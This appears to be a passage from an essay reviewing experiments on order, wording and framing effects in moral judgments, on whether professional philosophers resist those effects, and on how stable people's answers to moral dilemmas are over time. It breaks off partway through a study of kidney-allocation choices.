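Petrinovich and O'Neill also tested three series of dilemmas, giving each to people either in one order or in reverse. By their own analysis, order clearly mattered only in the series made up entirely of trolley cases.

Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2012), in *Order Effects in Moral Judgments*, reanalyzed those data and found that acts people normally accept seemed to lose support after an act people normally reject, while order seemed to have little effect on ratings of the rejected acts. One series combined Switch with a brain scan that kills a healthy person to save five, and with a surgeon who cuts up a healthy person for organs. Average agreement with turning the trolley was 2.9 when Switch came first and 1.5 when it came after the other two. Ratings of the scan and the surgery hardly changed. In the all-trolley series, agreement with Switch again changed with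 the order, but agreement with pushing the man off the bridge did not.

A pattern found by searching old data needs support from other data, and three studies provide some. Lanteri, Chelini and Rizzello (2008) found that 94% of people judged turning the trolley acceptable when Switch came first, and 78% when it came after Footbridge. For pushing the man, the figures were 46% and 48%. Demaree-Cotton reports that in the same experiment, the share who thought turning the trolley was *obligatory* fell even more, from 34% to 11%. Lombrozo (2009) also found that Switch lost support after Footbridge, and Nichols and Mallon (2006) found a marginal effect of the same kind. Both of these papers were about something else, which makes it less likely that the researchers were looking for a striking result.

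Wiegmann and colleagues then ran their own experiment with 50 participants at the University of Göttingen. In each version of the dilemma, a runaway train is heading for three workers, and Karl, who works in the control center, can save them in a way that kills one other person. The five versions ran from Footbridge to Switch through three intermediate cases, each slightly different from the next. Half of the participants began with Switch and half with Footbridge. After each version they answered "Should Karl perform the proposed action?" on a scale from 1 to 6, where 3 or less counted as disagreement. A separate group of 100 students had judged only one case each.

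| Case | Disagreed, judging it alone (20 people per case) | Disagreed, starting with Switch (25 people) | Disagreed, starting with Footbridge (25 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 15% | 32% | 68% |
| Run Over | 10% | 32% | 72% |
| Redirect | 30% | 40% | 72% |
| Trap | 40% | 52% | 80% |
| Footbridge | 80% | 76% | 80% |

Most people who saw Switch first approved of it, while most who saw it last disapproved. The order barely affected answers to Footbridge. Of the 20 people who began by rejecting the push in Footbridge, 17 also rejected Switch at the end. Of the 17 who began by accepting Switch, 11 rejected the push when they reached Footbridge.

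The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. With 25 people per group, an observed gap of 36 points is compatible with a true gap of about 10 to 60 points. Another reason for caution is that the table gives 32% for people who read Switch first and 15% for people who judged it alone. Neither group had read another case before answering, so the two figures should differ only because of chance and the difference between a laboratory and a campus. Demaree-Cotton adds that this was the smallest sample in her survey, and that only the initial instructions, not the question after each case, mentioned morality.

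Better evidence on the size of order effects comes from an experiment mainly about something else. In *Wording effects in moral judgments*, O'Hara, Sinnott-Armstrong and Sinnott-Armstrong (2010) gave 740 people online Switch, Loop and Footbridge, in that order or in reverse. Participants rated each case from 1 to 9, with higher numbers meaning less acceptable. The average rating across the three cases was 3.73 when Switch came first and 4.90 when Footbridge came first. Loop's group average changed most, by nearly two points, compared with about one point for Switch and less than half a point for Footbridge. Loop was always second, so it followed Switch in one order and Footbridge in the other. Liao and colleagues (2012) had a similar result for Loop. According to Demaree-Cotton, 34% of Liao's participants denied that diverting the trolley was permissible when they had just read Switch, compared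 with 56% when they had just read a case like Footbridge.

Large recent replications of these trolley experiments are hard to find, but some researchers have looked for order effects in new areas. *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making* (2025) reports five studies, with 1,023 participants, that test whether order also affects legal decisions, where consistency and precedent matter a great deal.

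Order effects also occur outside trolley problems. In *Social Roles and the Moral Judgment of Acts and Omissions* (Haidt and Baron, 1996), participants read about Nick, who is selling a 1984 Mazda and knows that a third of the cars from that year break down at around 50,000 miles. His has done 40,000. Kathy asks him which year had the defect, and he lies and says 1983. Participants rated how immoral this was when Kathy was a stranger, an acquaintance and a friend. Of those who read the stranger version first, 88% rated the lie to a friend as worse than the lie to a stranger, compared with 66% of those who read the friend version first.

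Haidt and Baron also compared harmful acts with harmful omissions, such as letting Kathy go on believing the wrong year. When participants read the omission first, 80% rated the act as worse, compared with 50% when they read the act first. The researchers thought people find it easier to add blame than to take it back, so someone who has just condemned Nick for lying is reluctant to judge him less harshly for keeping quiet.

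This result may be less secure than the trolley one. O'Hara and colleagues also had people judge a lie and an omission in both orders, and the gap between the two did not reliably depend on the order. They used different stories and a different rating scale, so this is not a direct failure to replicate. Haidt and Baron also inferred these comparisons from pairs of ratings. Two people might both believe that it is worse to lie to a friend, but one who had already given a very high number might not bother to adjust it.

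### "You" or John

Nadelhoffer and Feltz (2008) changed only the person at the switch in the trolley story. When the bystander was "you", 65% of participants said it was morally permissible to throw the switch, compared with 90% when he was "John".

Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013) found a larger gap with a story in which someone can save a group of captives only by shooting one of them. According to Demaree-Cotton's summary, 19% of the non-philosophers thought the person was morally obligated to shoot when the story called that person "you", compared with 53% when it used the name "Jim".

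These are framing effects only if it makes no moral difference who the agent is. Nadelhoffer and Feltz thought it obvious that throwing the switch can't be less permissible for me than for someone else in the same position, and Sinnott-Armstrong agrees. Demaree-Cotton is highly skeptical. Readers know nothing about Jim but a lot about their own abilities, feelings and likely motives, and they can guess how killing someone would affect them afterwards. Some of that could be morally relevant.

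The objection is fairly strong for the shooting, where a person might reasonably doubt that they could do it. It seems weaker for the trolley, since anyone can throw a switch, and it isn't clear why self-knowledge would push so many people in the same direction. A simpler explanation is that people hold themselves to stricter standards. That would also fit the finding of Kissinger-Knox and colleagues that people agreed more strongly that "you" ought to give up a train seat than that "Alex" should. Still, order effects better support the claim that intuitions are unreliable, because readers learn nothing about the bystander from a story's position in a questionnaire.

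### "Wrong", "forbidden" or "blameworthy"

Psychologists ask for moral judgments in many different words, which makes it hard to compare their results. To find out how much this matters, O'Hara and colleagues gave each of their 740 participants one of four adjectives ("wrong", "inappropriate", "forbidden" or "blameworthy"), with or without "morally" in front, and had them apply it to 15 stories. The stories included the trolley cases, taboo acts without a victim (such as incest), a stolen wallet, sex in public, lying, withholding information, a drunk driver who does or doesn't hit someone, and disgusting table manners.

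On the nine-point scale, the average rating was 5.81 for "wrong", 5.80 for "inappropriate", 5.59 for "forbidden" and 5.45 for "blameworthy". Adding "morally" lowered the average from 5.76 to 5.57. These differences were small and came mostly from two kinds of story. People rated the victimless acts 6.17 for "wrong" but 5.60 for "blameworthy", and they rated disgusting eating 4.09 without "morally" and 3.37 with it. Neither change moved the average across the middle of the scale. The choice of word made no detectable difference to judgments of the stories about deceit, the drunk driver, or the wallet and public sex.

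The word "morally" also made some difference in the trolley cases, but only when Switch came first. In that order, people reliably distinguished between Switch, Loop and Footbridge if they were asked to rate how "morally blameworthy" the acts were, but not if they were asked how "blameworthy" they were.

O'Hara and colleagues concluded that researchers can validly compare studies that use different words. This gives little support to Sinnott-Armstrong's argument, made two years earlier, that wording makes intuitions unreliable. The differences they did find also seem reasonable. Eating like a pig is inappropriate, but most people would not call it immoral, so adding "morally" changes the question.

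Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal (2017), in *It's not right but it's permitted*, suspected that the words used to ask for a moral judgment are not interchangeable, because some make people think about the law. They recruited 660 people online and showed each of them three versions of one sacrificial dilemma. In one version the act was legal, in another it carried four years in prison, and the third did not mention the law. Each person used all the terms, so the study compared wordings within participants rather than between groups.

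Average condemnation on a seven-point scale was about 3.4 when the act was legal, 3.9 when the story did not mention the law and 4.4 when the act was illegal. The law affected the answers for every term, but its effect was nearly twice as large for "impermissible" as for any other. People also judged the sacrifice more harshly when asked whether the agent "should" make it, or whether it was the "best action". The researchers suggest that people wanted to avoid looking cold and calculating. That is possible, but a simpler explanation is that "should" sets a higher standard than "permissible", since someone can think that the bystander may turn the trolley without thinking that he should.

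These results are not especially firm. When the researchers grouped the answers by dilemma instead of by participant, the choice of word no longer interacted with the law. They also cite a study by Gold, Pulford and Colman (2015) that found the opposite, with more people saying that the trolley *should* be diverted than saying that diverting it was permissible. It is hard to see how that could be a considered view, because whatever a person ought to do is presumably permissible.

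### Rating, choosing and filling in a number

In six studies with 719 people, *Moral preference reversals* (Landy, Lemli and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people's moral rankings of the same two acts depend on how a researcher asks for them, as shoppers' rankings of products sometimes do. Most of the comparisons were between killing one person directly, with gruesome violence, to save 100 others and killing one person indirectly, through an intervening mechanism, to save five.

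A poster on the same research, Landy, Lemli and colleagues' *Violations of Procedure Invariance in Moral Judgments of Sacrificial Dilemmas*, gives figures for several experiments. In one, 305 people rated the moral rightness of killings in six pairs of stories. Some saw only the direct killings and some only the indirect ones, and direct killing was rated clearly less right (0.13 against 1.32). Others rated both stories of each pair on the same page, and they rated direct killing higher than indirect killing (0.59 against 0.50).

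"Flipped" slightly overstates the result of this experiment. The two averages were almost equal when people saw the stories together, and the significance test was for the change between the two ways of asking, not for whether direct killing came out ahead. The change is also easy to explain, because readers have nothing to compare 100 lives with until they see both stories, and then they can hardly miss that 100 is twenty times as many as five.

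The differences were larger when people had to fill in a number. In the matching task, the researchers left out one of the numbers of lives saved, and participants supplied the number that would make the two killings equally right. For example, a participant might answer that a direct killing would have to save 20 people to be as right as an indirect killing that saves five. This implies that a direct killing that saves 100 is more right than the indirect killing that saves five. The table gives the average share of story pairs in which participants' answers favored direct killing.

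| Comparison | Participants | Choosing or rating | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the more right act, or matching | 97 | 60% | 92% |
| Rating both acts, or matching | 93 | 53% | 93% |
| The same students, in sessions about two weeks apart | 134 | 53% | 86% |

In the last row, the same people did both tasks, so the difference cannot come from comparing different people. In many cases, a person's answers to the two tasks must have implied opposite rankings.

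It is less clear that matching and choosing are equivalent questions. The matching task has an answer only if some number of lives saved would make the two killings equally right. Someone who thinks gruesome violence against an innocent person is wrong however many it saves can say so when choosing, but has no natural number to give when matching. A related experiment on the poster has the same problem. People who answered yes or no said it was right to kill one person directly to save 50 in an average of 4.02 stories out of six. Among people who instead gave the minimum number of lives that would make it right, the equivalent figure was 5.55. Part of the gap may come from people who thought no number would make it right.

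### Why the answers move

Loss aversion, the tendency to give a loss more weight than an equal gain, is one possible explanation for the effect of "kill" and "save", but it isn't enough on its own in the trolley case. The choice is between one death and five in the "kill" version, and between five lives saved and one in the "save" version, so anyone who simply compares the options should throw the switch in both. Loss aversion can explain the effect only if people judge each option more or less separately, so that an act described by the death it causes seems worse than the same act described by the lives it saves.

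Andow's results on the disease problem fit this. People counted the 400 deaths more heavily against the sure program when the wording used "dying", but the wording did not affect what they thought counted for or against the gamble. He tentatively suggests that people may favor the sure program in the "save" version partly because they don't think to count the 400 deaths against it, and not just because they treat risk differently.

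People who had just approved of Switch did not become more willing to push the man off the bridge. This is evidence against explaining order effects by a simple wish to be consistent with one's last answer, because such a wish should work in both directions. Petrinovich and O'Neill proposed something like this explanation.

Wiegmann and colleagues offer two possible reasons for the asymmetry, though they admit that their data cannot test either. The first is that people feel they have to justify a prohibition but not a permission. Someone who rejects the push thinks of a reason, such as "you must not kill an innocent person", and then notices that it applies to Switch as well, whereas someone who accepts Switch has no principle to apply to the next case. The second, taken from Lanteri and colleagues, is that pushing a man to his death provokes a strong emotion, which keeps the judgment of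 Footbridge stable and affects the judgments that follow, while Switch provokes no comparable emotion.

Wiegmann and Waldmann (2014) later proposed that reading one case can draw attention to part of the causal structure of another. In Footbridge, what the bystander does to the victim is impossible to overlook. A reader who then reads Switch may pay more attention to how turning the switch kills the one worker on the side track, and less to how it saves the five.

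If that is right, it isn't obvious that the reader has made a mistake. The lecture notes *Framing Effects* point out that Thomson might feel vindicated, because she compares cases to bring out morally relevant features. We would still need to explain why order matters once a person has seen both cases. Part of the explanation may be that Wiegmann and colleagues did not let participants change earlier answers. Someone who approved of Switch but had second thoughts after reading Footbridge could not say so. An experiment that allowed revisions at the end could help separate a new insight from a wish to be consistent. If people had learned something from the comparison, the two groups' final answers should move closer together.

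Landy and colleagues take the more radical view that people at least sometimes have no settled judgment before they are asked, and construct one to suit the task. Participants who said they trusted their intuitions were somewhat more likely to reverse their judgments (a correlation of 0.24).

### Judgments that resist framing

Footbridge is the clearest example of a judgment that order barely affects. In Göttingen, where the figures were 76% and 80%, this could be partly because so many participants already rejected the push that there was little room for more disapproval. That can't explain the 46% and 48% that Lanteri and colleagues found, because their participants were almost evenly divided. So people can disagree with each other about a case without their answers depending on its place in the series.

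In O'Hara and colleagues' experiment, order changed the overall level of disapproval only for the trolley cases and the disgusting eating. It did not reliably make judgments of deceit, drunk driving, the stolen wallet or incest harsher or milder. These topics are closer to the moral questions that people face in life, or at least already have opinions about.

Demaree-Cotton points out that in research outside ethics, framing effects shrink or disappear when people hold strong attitudes, have a personal stake or are judging something extreme. Trolley problems are unfamiliar, concern strangers and are hard to answer, so they may be about the most likely questions to produce framing effects. She acknowledges that researchers still need to test whether the effects are weaker for ordinary moral questions.

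Some intuitionists would rely instead on judgments about what counts for or against an act. Ross thought these were self-evident, but that judgments about what a bystander ought to do were not. The philosopher Philip Stratton-Lake predicted that reframing a case would not change people's intuitions about what counts for or against an act. Whatever people conclude about the trolley, he found it hard to imagine anyone denying that killing an innocent person counts against an act, or that saving five counts in favor of it.

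Andow tested the prediction, with mixed results. Changing "Abigail" to "you" made no detectable difference in two experiments with about 200 people each. The order of the cases sometimes affected answers. In one experiment, 82% of participants agreed that saving the five counted in favor of acting in Switch when they read Switch first, but only 69% agreed when they had just read Footbridge. A second experiment, with different instructions, found no reliable effect of order. Andow also found more disagreement than Stratton-Lake had thought imaginable. In the early experiments, about a quarter of participants would not agree that the bystander's death counted against the act. When people judged both Switch and Footbridge, nearly a fifth accepted one of these claims for one case and rejected it for the other.

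Those people may have misread "counts against" as "settles the matter". Andow ran a further experiment with 300 people to rule this out. He explained to participants that there can be moral reasons on both sides of a difficult choice, then asked whether the bystander's death was "at least one moral reason" against acting. For Switch, 90% agreed when that case came first and 78% when it came after Footbridge. Agreement that saving the five was a reason in favor also fell, to 75%.

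Andow thinks his experiments as a whole leave the burden of proof on the critics of intuitionism. But the clearest wording produced one of the clearest order effects, which counts against blaming the earlier results on confusion. The effect is also puzzling, because reading about a man being pushed off a bridge made people *less* likely to count a death as a reason against throwing the switch.

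## Whether professional philosophers are affected too

Most participants in the experiments on wording and order were students or online volunteers. A philosopher who uses moral intuitions as evidence can reply that she uses her own, and that her training has made them more reliable. Philosophers call this reply the expertise defense. Kirk Ludwig supported it by comparing philosophers to mathematicians, whom nobody distrusts just because ordinary people have unreliable intuitions about infinite series. Rini repeats the comparison in *How not to test for philosophical expertise*.

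*An Empirical Perspective on Moral Expertise* reports a survey of 4,087 philosophers from 96 countries. Most of them believed that philosophers are better than other people at both analyzing and judging moral problems.

Whether they are right is partly a factual question. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013), in *Moral intuitions*, point out that the defense works only if philosophers' intuitions are different from other people's and less affected by irrelevant factors. There was some reason for doubt before anyone ran an experiment, because a chess player who misjudges a position tends to lose, but nothing comparable happens to a philosopher who misjudges a trolley case. Jonathan Weinberg and his colleagues argued in 2010 that philosophical training is unlikely to provide the kind of feedback that produces real expertise.

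### The first test with philosophers

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, presented pairs of moral cases in varying order to professional philosophers, academics in other fields and non-academics. Some pairs were trolley cases. Others concerned moral luck (a drunk driver who hits a tree, and one who hits a girl) or the difference between acting and failing to act (snatching a drowning person's life vest, and not offering one).

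For the trolley cases, the researchers counted how many people gave Switch and Footbridge the same rating on a seven-point scale. People who first condemn the push in Footbridge tend to judge Switch harshly afterwards, so more of them rate the two cases the same.

| Group | Rated both cases the same, Switch first | Rated both cases the same, Footbridge first |
|---|---|---|
| People outside universities | 53% | 68% |
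| Academics in other fields | 55% | 71% |
| Philosophers | 54% | 73% |
| Philosophers with a PhD who specialized or claimed competence in ethics | 50% | 75% |

The shift was 19 points for philosophers and 15 or 16 for everyone else, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The 25-point shift in the last row comes from a subgroup of only 91 people, so it is not good evidence that ethicists are more affected than others, though nothing in the table suggests that they are less affected.

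At the end, the researchers asked about the doctrine of double effect, the principle that it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good end than as a side effect of pursuing it. Many philosophers use this principle to explain why the bystander may turn the trolley but may not push the man. Among philosophers who had read Switch first, 62% endorsed it, compared with 46% of those who had read Footbridge first. Endorsement was 70% when the order of the moral luck cases also favored treating paired cases differently, and 28% when both orders favored treating them alike.

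This was more worrying than the results in the table, because philosophers are supposed to use general principles to check their reactions to cases. They had all read the same cases before they answered. Schwitzgebel and Cushman suspected that many had chosen a principle to fit the verdicts they had just given. The evidence was mixed, though, because the order of the cases had no such effect on philosophers' view of the principle that acting is worse than failing to act.

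### An attempt to make the effects go away

In a second study, *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman looked for a level of expertise or reflection that would reduce these effects. Earlier findings were mixed. Philosophers do unusually well on a test of simple math problems that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. But intelligence analysts, who are also highly trained, had shown larger framing effects than college students on the disease problem.

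The researchers emailed members of American philosophy departments and comparison departments, and asked them to forward the invitation. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all PhDs, and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. The second group is a good comparison because it separates training in philosophy from education in general.

Each participant judged Switch and either Footbridge or a version in which a lever drops the victim through a trapdoor. They then answered two problems modeled on the disease problem, one worded in terms of people saved and the other in terms of people dying. Half of the participants were told to consider arguments on both sides and to think about how they would respond if the case were described differently. They also had to wait at least 15 seconds after reading each case before answering.

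In the whole sample, 24% of respondents rated Switch and Footbridge the same when Switch came first, and 45% did when it came second. With the trapdoor version, the figures were 46% and 70%. The average rating of Switch, on a scale where 7 meant "extremely morally bad", was 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second. Footbridge was rated 5.5 when it came first and 5.2 when it came second, so in a sample this large even that judgment depended slightly on order.

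Wording had a bigger effect. The table shows answers to whichever of the two disaster problems came first.

| Group | Chose the gamble, "saved" wording | Chose the gamble, "die" wording |
|---|---|---|
| Philosophers | 32% | 79% |
| Other academics | 43% | 83% |

Schwitzgebel and Cushman doubt that people chose differently because they took "200 people will be saved" to mean "at least 200". The wording of the second problem invited the same reading, but answers to it were split more evenly. People who know the literature on framing would presumably also realize that the numbers are meant to be exact.

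The instructions to reflect doubled the median response time for the first trolley case, from 49 to 98 seconds, and people who had time to reflect were less likely to rate the two trolley cases the same (39% against 54%). But neither the order effects nor the framing effects were detectably smaller. It is hard to know how much a minute and a half of thought shows about longer reflection, since a philosopher writing a paper may think about a case for months.

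Philosophers who said they were already familiar with trolley problems and the doctrine of double effect (77%) were not reliably less affected by order than the other philosophers. Nor were those who said they had held a stable opinion about them (40%) or those who claimed expertise on them (20%). Among professors specializing in ethics, the share who rated the two trolley cases the same rose from 26% when Switch came first to 56% when it came second. Among the remaining philosophers, it rose from 42% to 52%. The researchers warn against making much of the difference between these two groups, because they made many such comparisons.

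"No less affected" overstates the result a little. Going by the figures for those two subgroups, the shift among all the philosophers was about 14 points, compared with about 22 in the whole sample. Philosophers tended to show smaller order effects on this measure, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). The study would very probably have detected complete immunity to order effects, but it could have missed a moderate advantage. For the "saved" and "die" wordings, the philosophers' framing effect was slightly larger than the comparison group's.

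The second study did not replicate the most striking result from 2012. Of the philosophers who read Switch first, 59% endorsed the doctrine of double effect, compared with 62% of those who read it second. Philosophers' views on a different principle did depend on which cases they had read. Among those who had read the trapdoor version, 32% said that harming someone in a personal, face-to-face way was morally *better* than doing it impersonally, compared with 22% of those who had read Footbridge. Several differences between the two studies might explain the failure to replicate, but the evidence that order changes philosophers' principles is now much weaker than the evidence that it changes their verdicts on cases.

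### "You" and Jim again

Tobia and colleagues also gave their story about shooting a captive to 62 philosophers with PhDs at a 2011 conference. The difference between the "you" and "Jim" versions was the reverse of the one among students. The researchers then gave 49 philosophers the trolley story that Nadelhoffer and Feltz had used, and again found the reverse of the students' pattern.

| Question | Students, "you" | Students, named man | Philosophers, "you" | Philosophers, named man |
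|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obligated to shoot one captive? | 19% | 53% | 36% | 9% |
| Permissible to throw the switch? | 65% | 90% | 89% | 64% |

If these results are right, the philosophers' intuitions were different but not better. A defender could say they were responding to something relevant, perhaps a belief that their own motives would be purer than Jim's. Tobia and colleagues answer that the defender would have to show both that philosophers believe this about themselves and that it is true.

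The reversal may not be a real effect. Each group had only about thirty philosophers, so 36% and 9% are about ten people and three. A later team replicated the finding, but in a much larger experiment, reported in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, Horvath and Wiegmann found no reliable difference of this kind in either philosophers or laypeople. They also mention another failed replication, and think the effect probably doesn't exist. The reversal is now weak evidence against the expertise defense.

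### Extra options and a shark

Wiegmann, Horvath and Meyer (2020), in *Intuitive Expertise and Irrelevant Options*, tested the philosopher Peter Unger's prediction that people who reject the push in a case like Footbridge would change their minds if the story offered further options that have no bearing on whether pushing is right. The extra options did raise people's ratings of the push, and expert moral philosophers were no less susceptible than laypeople. Changes of order affect judgments about Footbridge less than judgments about other cases, but irrelevant options can evidently still shift them.

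Horvath and Wiegmann's experiment, first circulated in 2020, tested more kinds of framing than any earlier study of ethicists. They chose five effects from research on judgment and decision-making and wrote a moral case for each. In one, Carl sees a shark heading for five swimmers. He can divert it by making loud noises, but it will then kill a fisherman swimming in between. Participants rated whether Carl should make noises "which will result in" either the five being saved or the fisherman being killed. Everyone had read about both results, so the two versions differed only in which result the question mentioned.

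Across the five cases combined, framing affected both philosophers and laypeople. The effect was larger for laypeople, but the difference was not statistically significant. The disease problem produced the largest effect and was the only case that clearly affected philosophers. It also clearly affected laypeople, as did the wording of the shark question. On a more lenient statistical test, three of the five framings affected philosophers and four affected laypeople.

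In the 2020 preprint of the paper, the researchers concluded that moral philosophers were less biased than laypeople in two of the cases, the shark and the disease problem. Schwitzgebel asked whether they had corrected for making several comparisons. They hadn't, and they acknowledged that with a correction, only the advantage on the disease problem would remain statistically significant. But the 2015 study found no advantage on that problem. The conflict might be due to chance, differences in the wording, or the comparison groups, since the 2015 study compared philosophers with other academics rather than with laypeople. If the comparison groups explain it, the advantage comes from education in general and not from philosophy.

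Horvath and Wiegmann call their findings "cold comfort" for the expertise defense, because nobody could have predicted without experiments which framings philosophers would resist. That seems fair, since a philosopher can't rely on the defense if it holds for only some framings and she doesn't know which kind she is facing.

### Whether these are tests of expertise

Rini suggests that philosophical experts might have better intuitions, or might make better use of the ones they have, by discarding those that are hesitant or unstable. The second idea has a precedent in John Rawls, who wrote in 1951 that moral theory should start from "considered judgments", which are confident and stable over time. A questionnaire that asks for an immediate rating tests only the quality of intuitions. The questions about the doctrine of double effect came closer to testing how well philosophers use them, with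 mixed results. *Philosophical expertise under the microscope* (2020) also argues that the defense can be partly vindicated, once it takes account of the different practices involved in philosophical inquiry.

Rini's main objection is that the cases were too famous. A layperson who reads Switch has to work out an answer, but a philosopher who has taught it for years can remember one. Peter Singer, for example, wouldn't need to consult his intuitions if someone asked him whether we should give money to relieve distant poverty, because he has been writing about the question for decades. The two groups were therefore probably doing different tasks.

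There is some evidence that philosophers learn answers in this way. Daily Nous reports in *Does Studying Philosophy Develop Special Skills That Improve One's Intuitions?* that Bartosz Maćkiewicz, Katarzyna Kuś and Witold Hensel followed philosophy students at the University of Warsaw for three and a half years and compared them with cognitive science students. Around the time of a compulsory ethics course, the philosophy students' judgments changed on Thomson's case, in which a person is connected without consent to a violinist who needs the use of that person's kidneys. Their judgments about the experience machine, a device that would give its user any experience they liked, did not change. The researchers suspect that the students had adopted the standard answers to the cases they studied rather than acquiring a general skill. The students were undergraduates, and the comparison group had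 also taken some philosophy, so the study doesn't establish what decades of professional work do.

But remembered answers shouldn't depend on order, and many of the philosophers' answers did. Rini thinks the most likely explanations are that some philosophers had never formed an opinion about these cases, and that others had no single past answer to remember. Neither would threaten philosophy much, as long as these philosophers aren't the ones who build theories on the cases. The experiments are compatible with that, since answers could shift by 20 points even if most philosophers were unaffected.

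In 2015, Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked philosophers how familiar they were with the cases and whether their opinions were stable, partly to meet this objection. Those who reported a stable opinion were no less affected by order, which counts against the objection. Rini replies that few professionals like to call their own opinions unstable, so the answers may not identify the philosophers whose opinions are stable. She would rather test philosophers who rely on a particular intuition in their work and believe it to be reliable. Schwitzgebel and Cushman would not expect someone like Thomson, who wrote much of the literature on trolley cases, to change her verdict with the order of the questions, but they have not found the level of expertise at which the effect disappears.

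Studies in which volunteers answer famous puzzles in a single session can't settle this disagreement. It would help to test philosophers on less familiar cases that resemble the ones in their own work, then repeat the questions a few weeks later to see whether their answers change.

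## Asking the same people the same moral question again

Most of the experiments described so far gave different versions of a case to different people. They therefore could not show which people would have answered differently if given another version, or how many would have changed their answer if asked the same question again. To find out, researchers have to ask the same people more than once.

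### What a comparison of groups leaves open

Because the difference between two groups is a net figure, it gives only a minimum for the flip share, the share of people who would give opposite answers to the two versions. If p is the share who say yes to one version and q is the share who say yes to the other, then:

|p − q| ≤ flip share ≤ the smaller of (p + q) and (2 − p − q)

The upper limit holds because everyone who flips says yes once and no once. When Lanteri and colleagues varied the order of Switch and Footbridge, 94% of one group and 78% of the other accepted turning the trolley. If we ignore chance differences between the groups, the flip share is between 16% and 28%. In the disease problem, 72% and 22% favored the sure program, so the limits are much further apart, at 50% and 94%.

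If each person judges both versions of a question, researchers can count how many people change their answer. In *Moral framing effects within subjects*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021) argued that between-group experiments alone cannot show how widespread moral framing effects are or how much they count against the reliability of moral judgments. They tested four types of framing effect on the same people and concluded that their results strengthen the case against the reliability of some moral judgments. Landy and colleagues found that their reversal between separate and side-by-side judgments also occurred when the same people made both.

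In same-person designs, people may remember their first answer and repeat it to seem consistent, which would hide a framing effect. They may also guess what the researcher is looking for. Order effects are especially hard to test this way, because people have already read Switch by the time they see the dilemmas in a different order.

Researchers can also easily blame the frame for changes that would have happened without it. Suppose 20% of participants give opposite answers to two wordings of a case, a week apart. If 14% would have given opposite answers to the same wording a week apart, the new wording may account for only about 6 of the 20 percentage points. The direction of the changes helps to distinguish a framing effect from wavering. If people are only wavering, about as many should move from yes to no as from no to yes, whereas a frame that affects most people in the same way moves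 them mostly in one direction. But a frame that pushes some people toward yes and others toward no would look just like wavering. To detect that kind of effect, researchers need to know how often people change their answers when nothing relevant has changed.

The amount of inconsistency also depends on what counts as a change. In the main experiment of *Fallible but improvable* (2026), a conference paper, 1,313 people each judged five pairs of cases that the researchers considered morally equivalent. People gave the two cases different ratings in 62% of the pairs, but a difference of one point on a six-point scale was enough to count. Each person's differences over the five pairs added up to 5.16 on average, out of a possible 25. That is about one point per pair, which is a small inconsistency.

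### The same dilemmas a week later

Rehren (2020), in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, describes a study from a joint project with Sinnott-Armstrong that asked people the same moral questions twice. Participants, mostly from Britain, read six sacrificial dilemmas online and read them again in the same order 6 to 8 days later. The researchers changed only the characters' names, to make people less likely to recognize the stories. In each dilemma, an agent could cause one person's death so that five people would live. Participants rated whether the agent should do it from 1 ("definitely should") to 7 ("definitely should not"), with 4 meaning "neither".

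Of the 461 people recruited, 288 completed the first two sessions and passed the attention checks. The average correlation between their first and second ratings was 0.66, where 1 means the first rating predicts the second perfectly and 0 means it doesn't help predict it. Psychologists often treat 0.7 as adequate for a questionnaire, but that threshold is only a convention, and the correlation doesn't show how many people changed their minds.

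Reversals are easier to interpret. On average, 14% of participants crossed the midpoint on a given case, going from "should" to "should not" or the other way. Few of these can have been hesitant moves from 3 to 5, since the average change was about 3.6 points. A further 11% moved on to or off the midpoint. Someone who answered by tossing a coin would reverse half the time, so the answers were far from random. Across the six cases, 46% of participants never reversed, and most of the others reversed on only one or two, so most of the changes did not come from a few erratic people.

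The researchers invited everyone back for a third session after another 6 to 8 days, and 241 people completed all three. The table shows how many of them reversed their answers.

| Case | What the agent would do | Reversed, session 1 to 2 | Reversed, session 2 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas | Redirect poison gas from a room with five workers to a room with one | 20% | 16% |
| Shark | Make noises that draw a shark away from five swimmers and toward one | 17% | 17% |
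| Expedition | Cut a fellow hostage's throat, as a guard's price for helping the others escape | 17% | 15% |
| Footbridge | Push a large man in front of a runaway railroad car | 11% | 7% |
| Baby | Smother her own crying baby so that soldiers don't find and kill everyone | 11% | 10% |
| Transplant | Kill a patient during surgery to get organs for five others | 6% | 6% |

Order barely affected judgments of Footbridge in most of the earlier experiments, and judgments of it were also fairly steady here. Judgments of Gas and Shark, which resemble Switch in that the agent redirects an existing threat, were among the least steady. So the cases most affected by order seem to be much the same ones that people judge differently a week later, perhaps because people have weaker opinions about them.

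Sacrificial dilemmas are difficult by design, so Rehren expected them to produce less stable judgments than other moral questions. He reanalyzed data from Hatemi, Crabtree and Smith, who had repeatedly given 127 people a questionnaire of short moral statements. One statement was that it is wrong for rich children to inherit a lot of money while poor children inherit nothing. Depending on the type of statement, between 13% and 20% of people switched sides over about two and a half years, and between 10% and 15% over the following year. Rehren concluded that judgments about sacrificial dilemmas are not unusually unstable.

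People reversed their answers to the dilemmas after one week about as often as they reversed their answers to the questionnaire after more than two years, which makes the comparison less reassuring for the dilemmas. If opinions drift over time, the dilemmas would probably have the higher reversal rate over an equal interval. Alternatively, most of the reversals in both studies may come from something that happens each time a person answers, in which case the length of the interval hardly matters.

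### Choosing between kidney patients

Developers who want to teach a machine moral preferences often show people two options and ask which is better. Findings about pushing people off bridges may not apply to such questions. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) tested this with a realistic medical choice in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*. They showed people descriptions of two fictional patients and asked which should get the only available kidney.

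Participants did up to ten sessions over two weeks, with 60 pairs of patients in each. Most pairs were random, but the same six appeared in every session. The researchers varied which patient was on the left and the order of the features to make the repeats harder to notice. They recruited 30 people for one study and 82 for another, but analyzed only those who had given at least 300 answers, which left 19 and 52.

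In the larger study, one of the repeated pairs was:

| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained | 10 | 20 |
| Elderly dependents | 1 | 0 |
| Years on the waiting list | 5 | 3 |
| Weekly hours able to work afterwards | 20 | 40 |
| Weight | Underweight | Obese |

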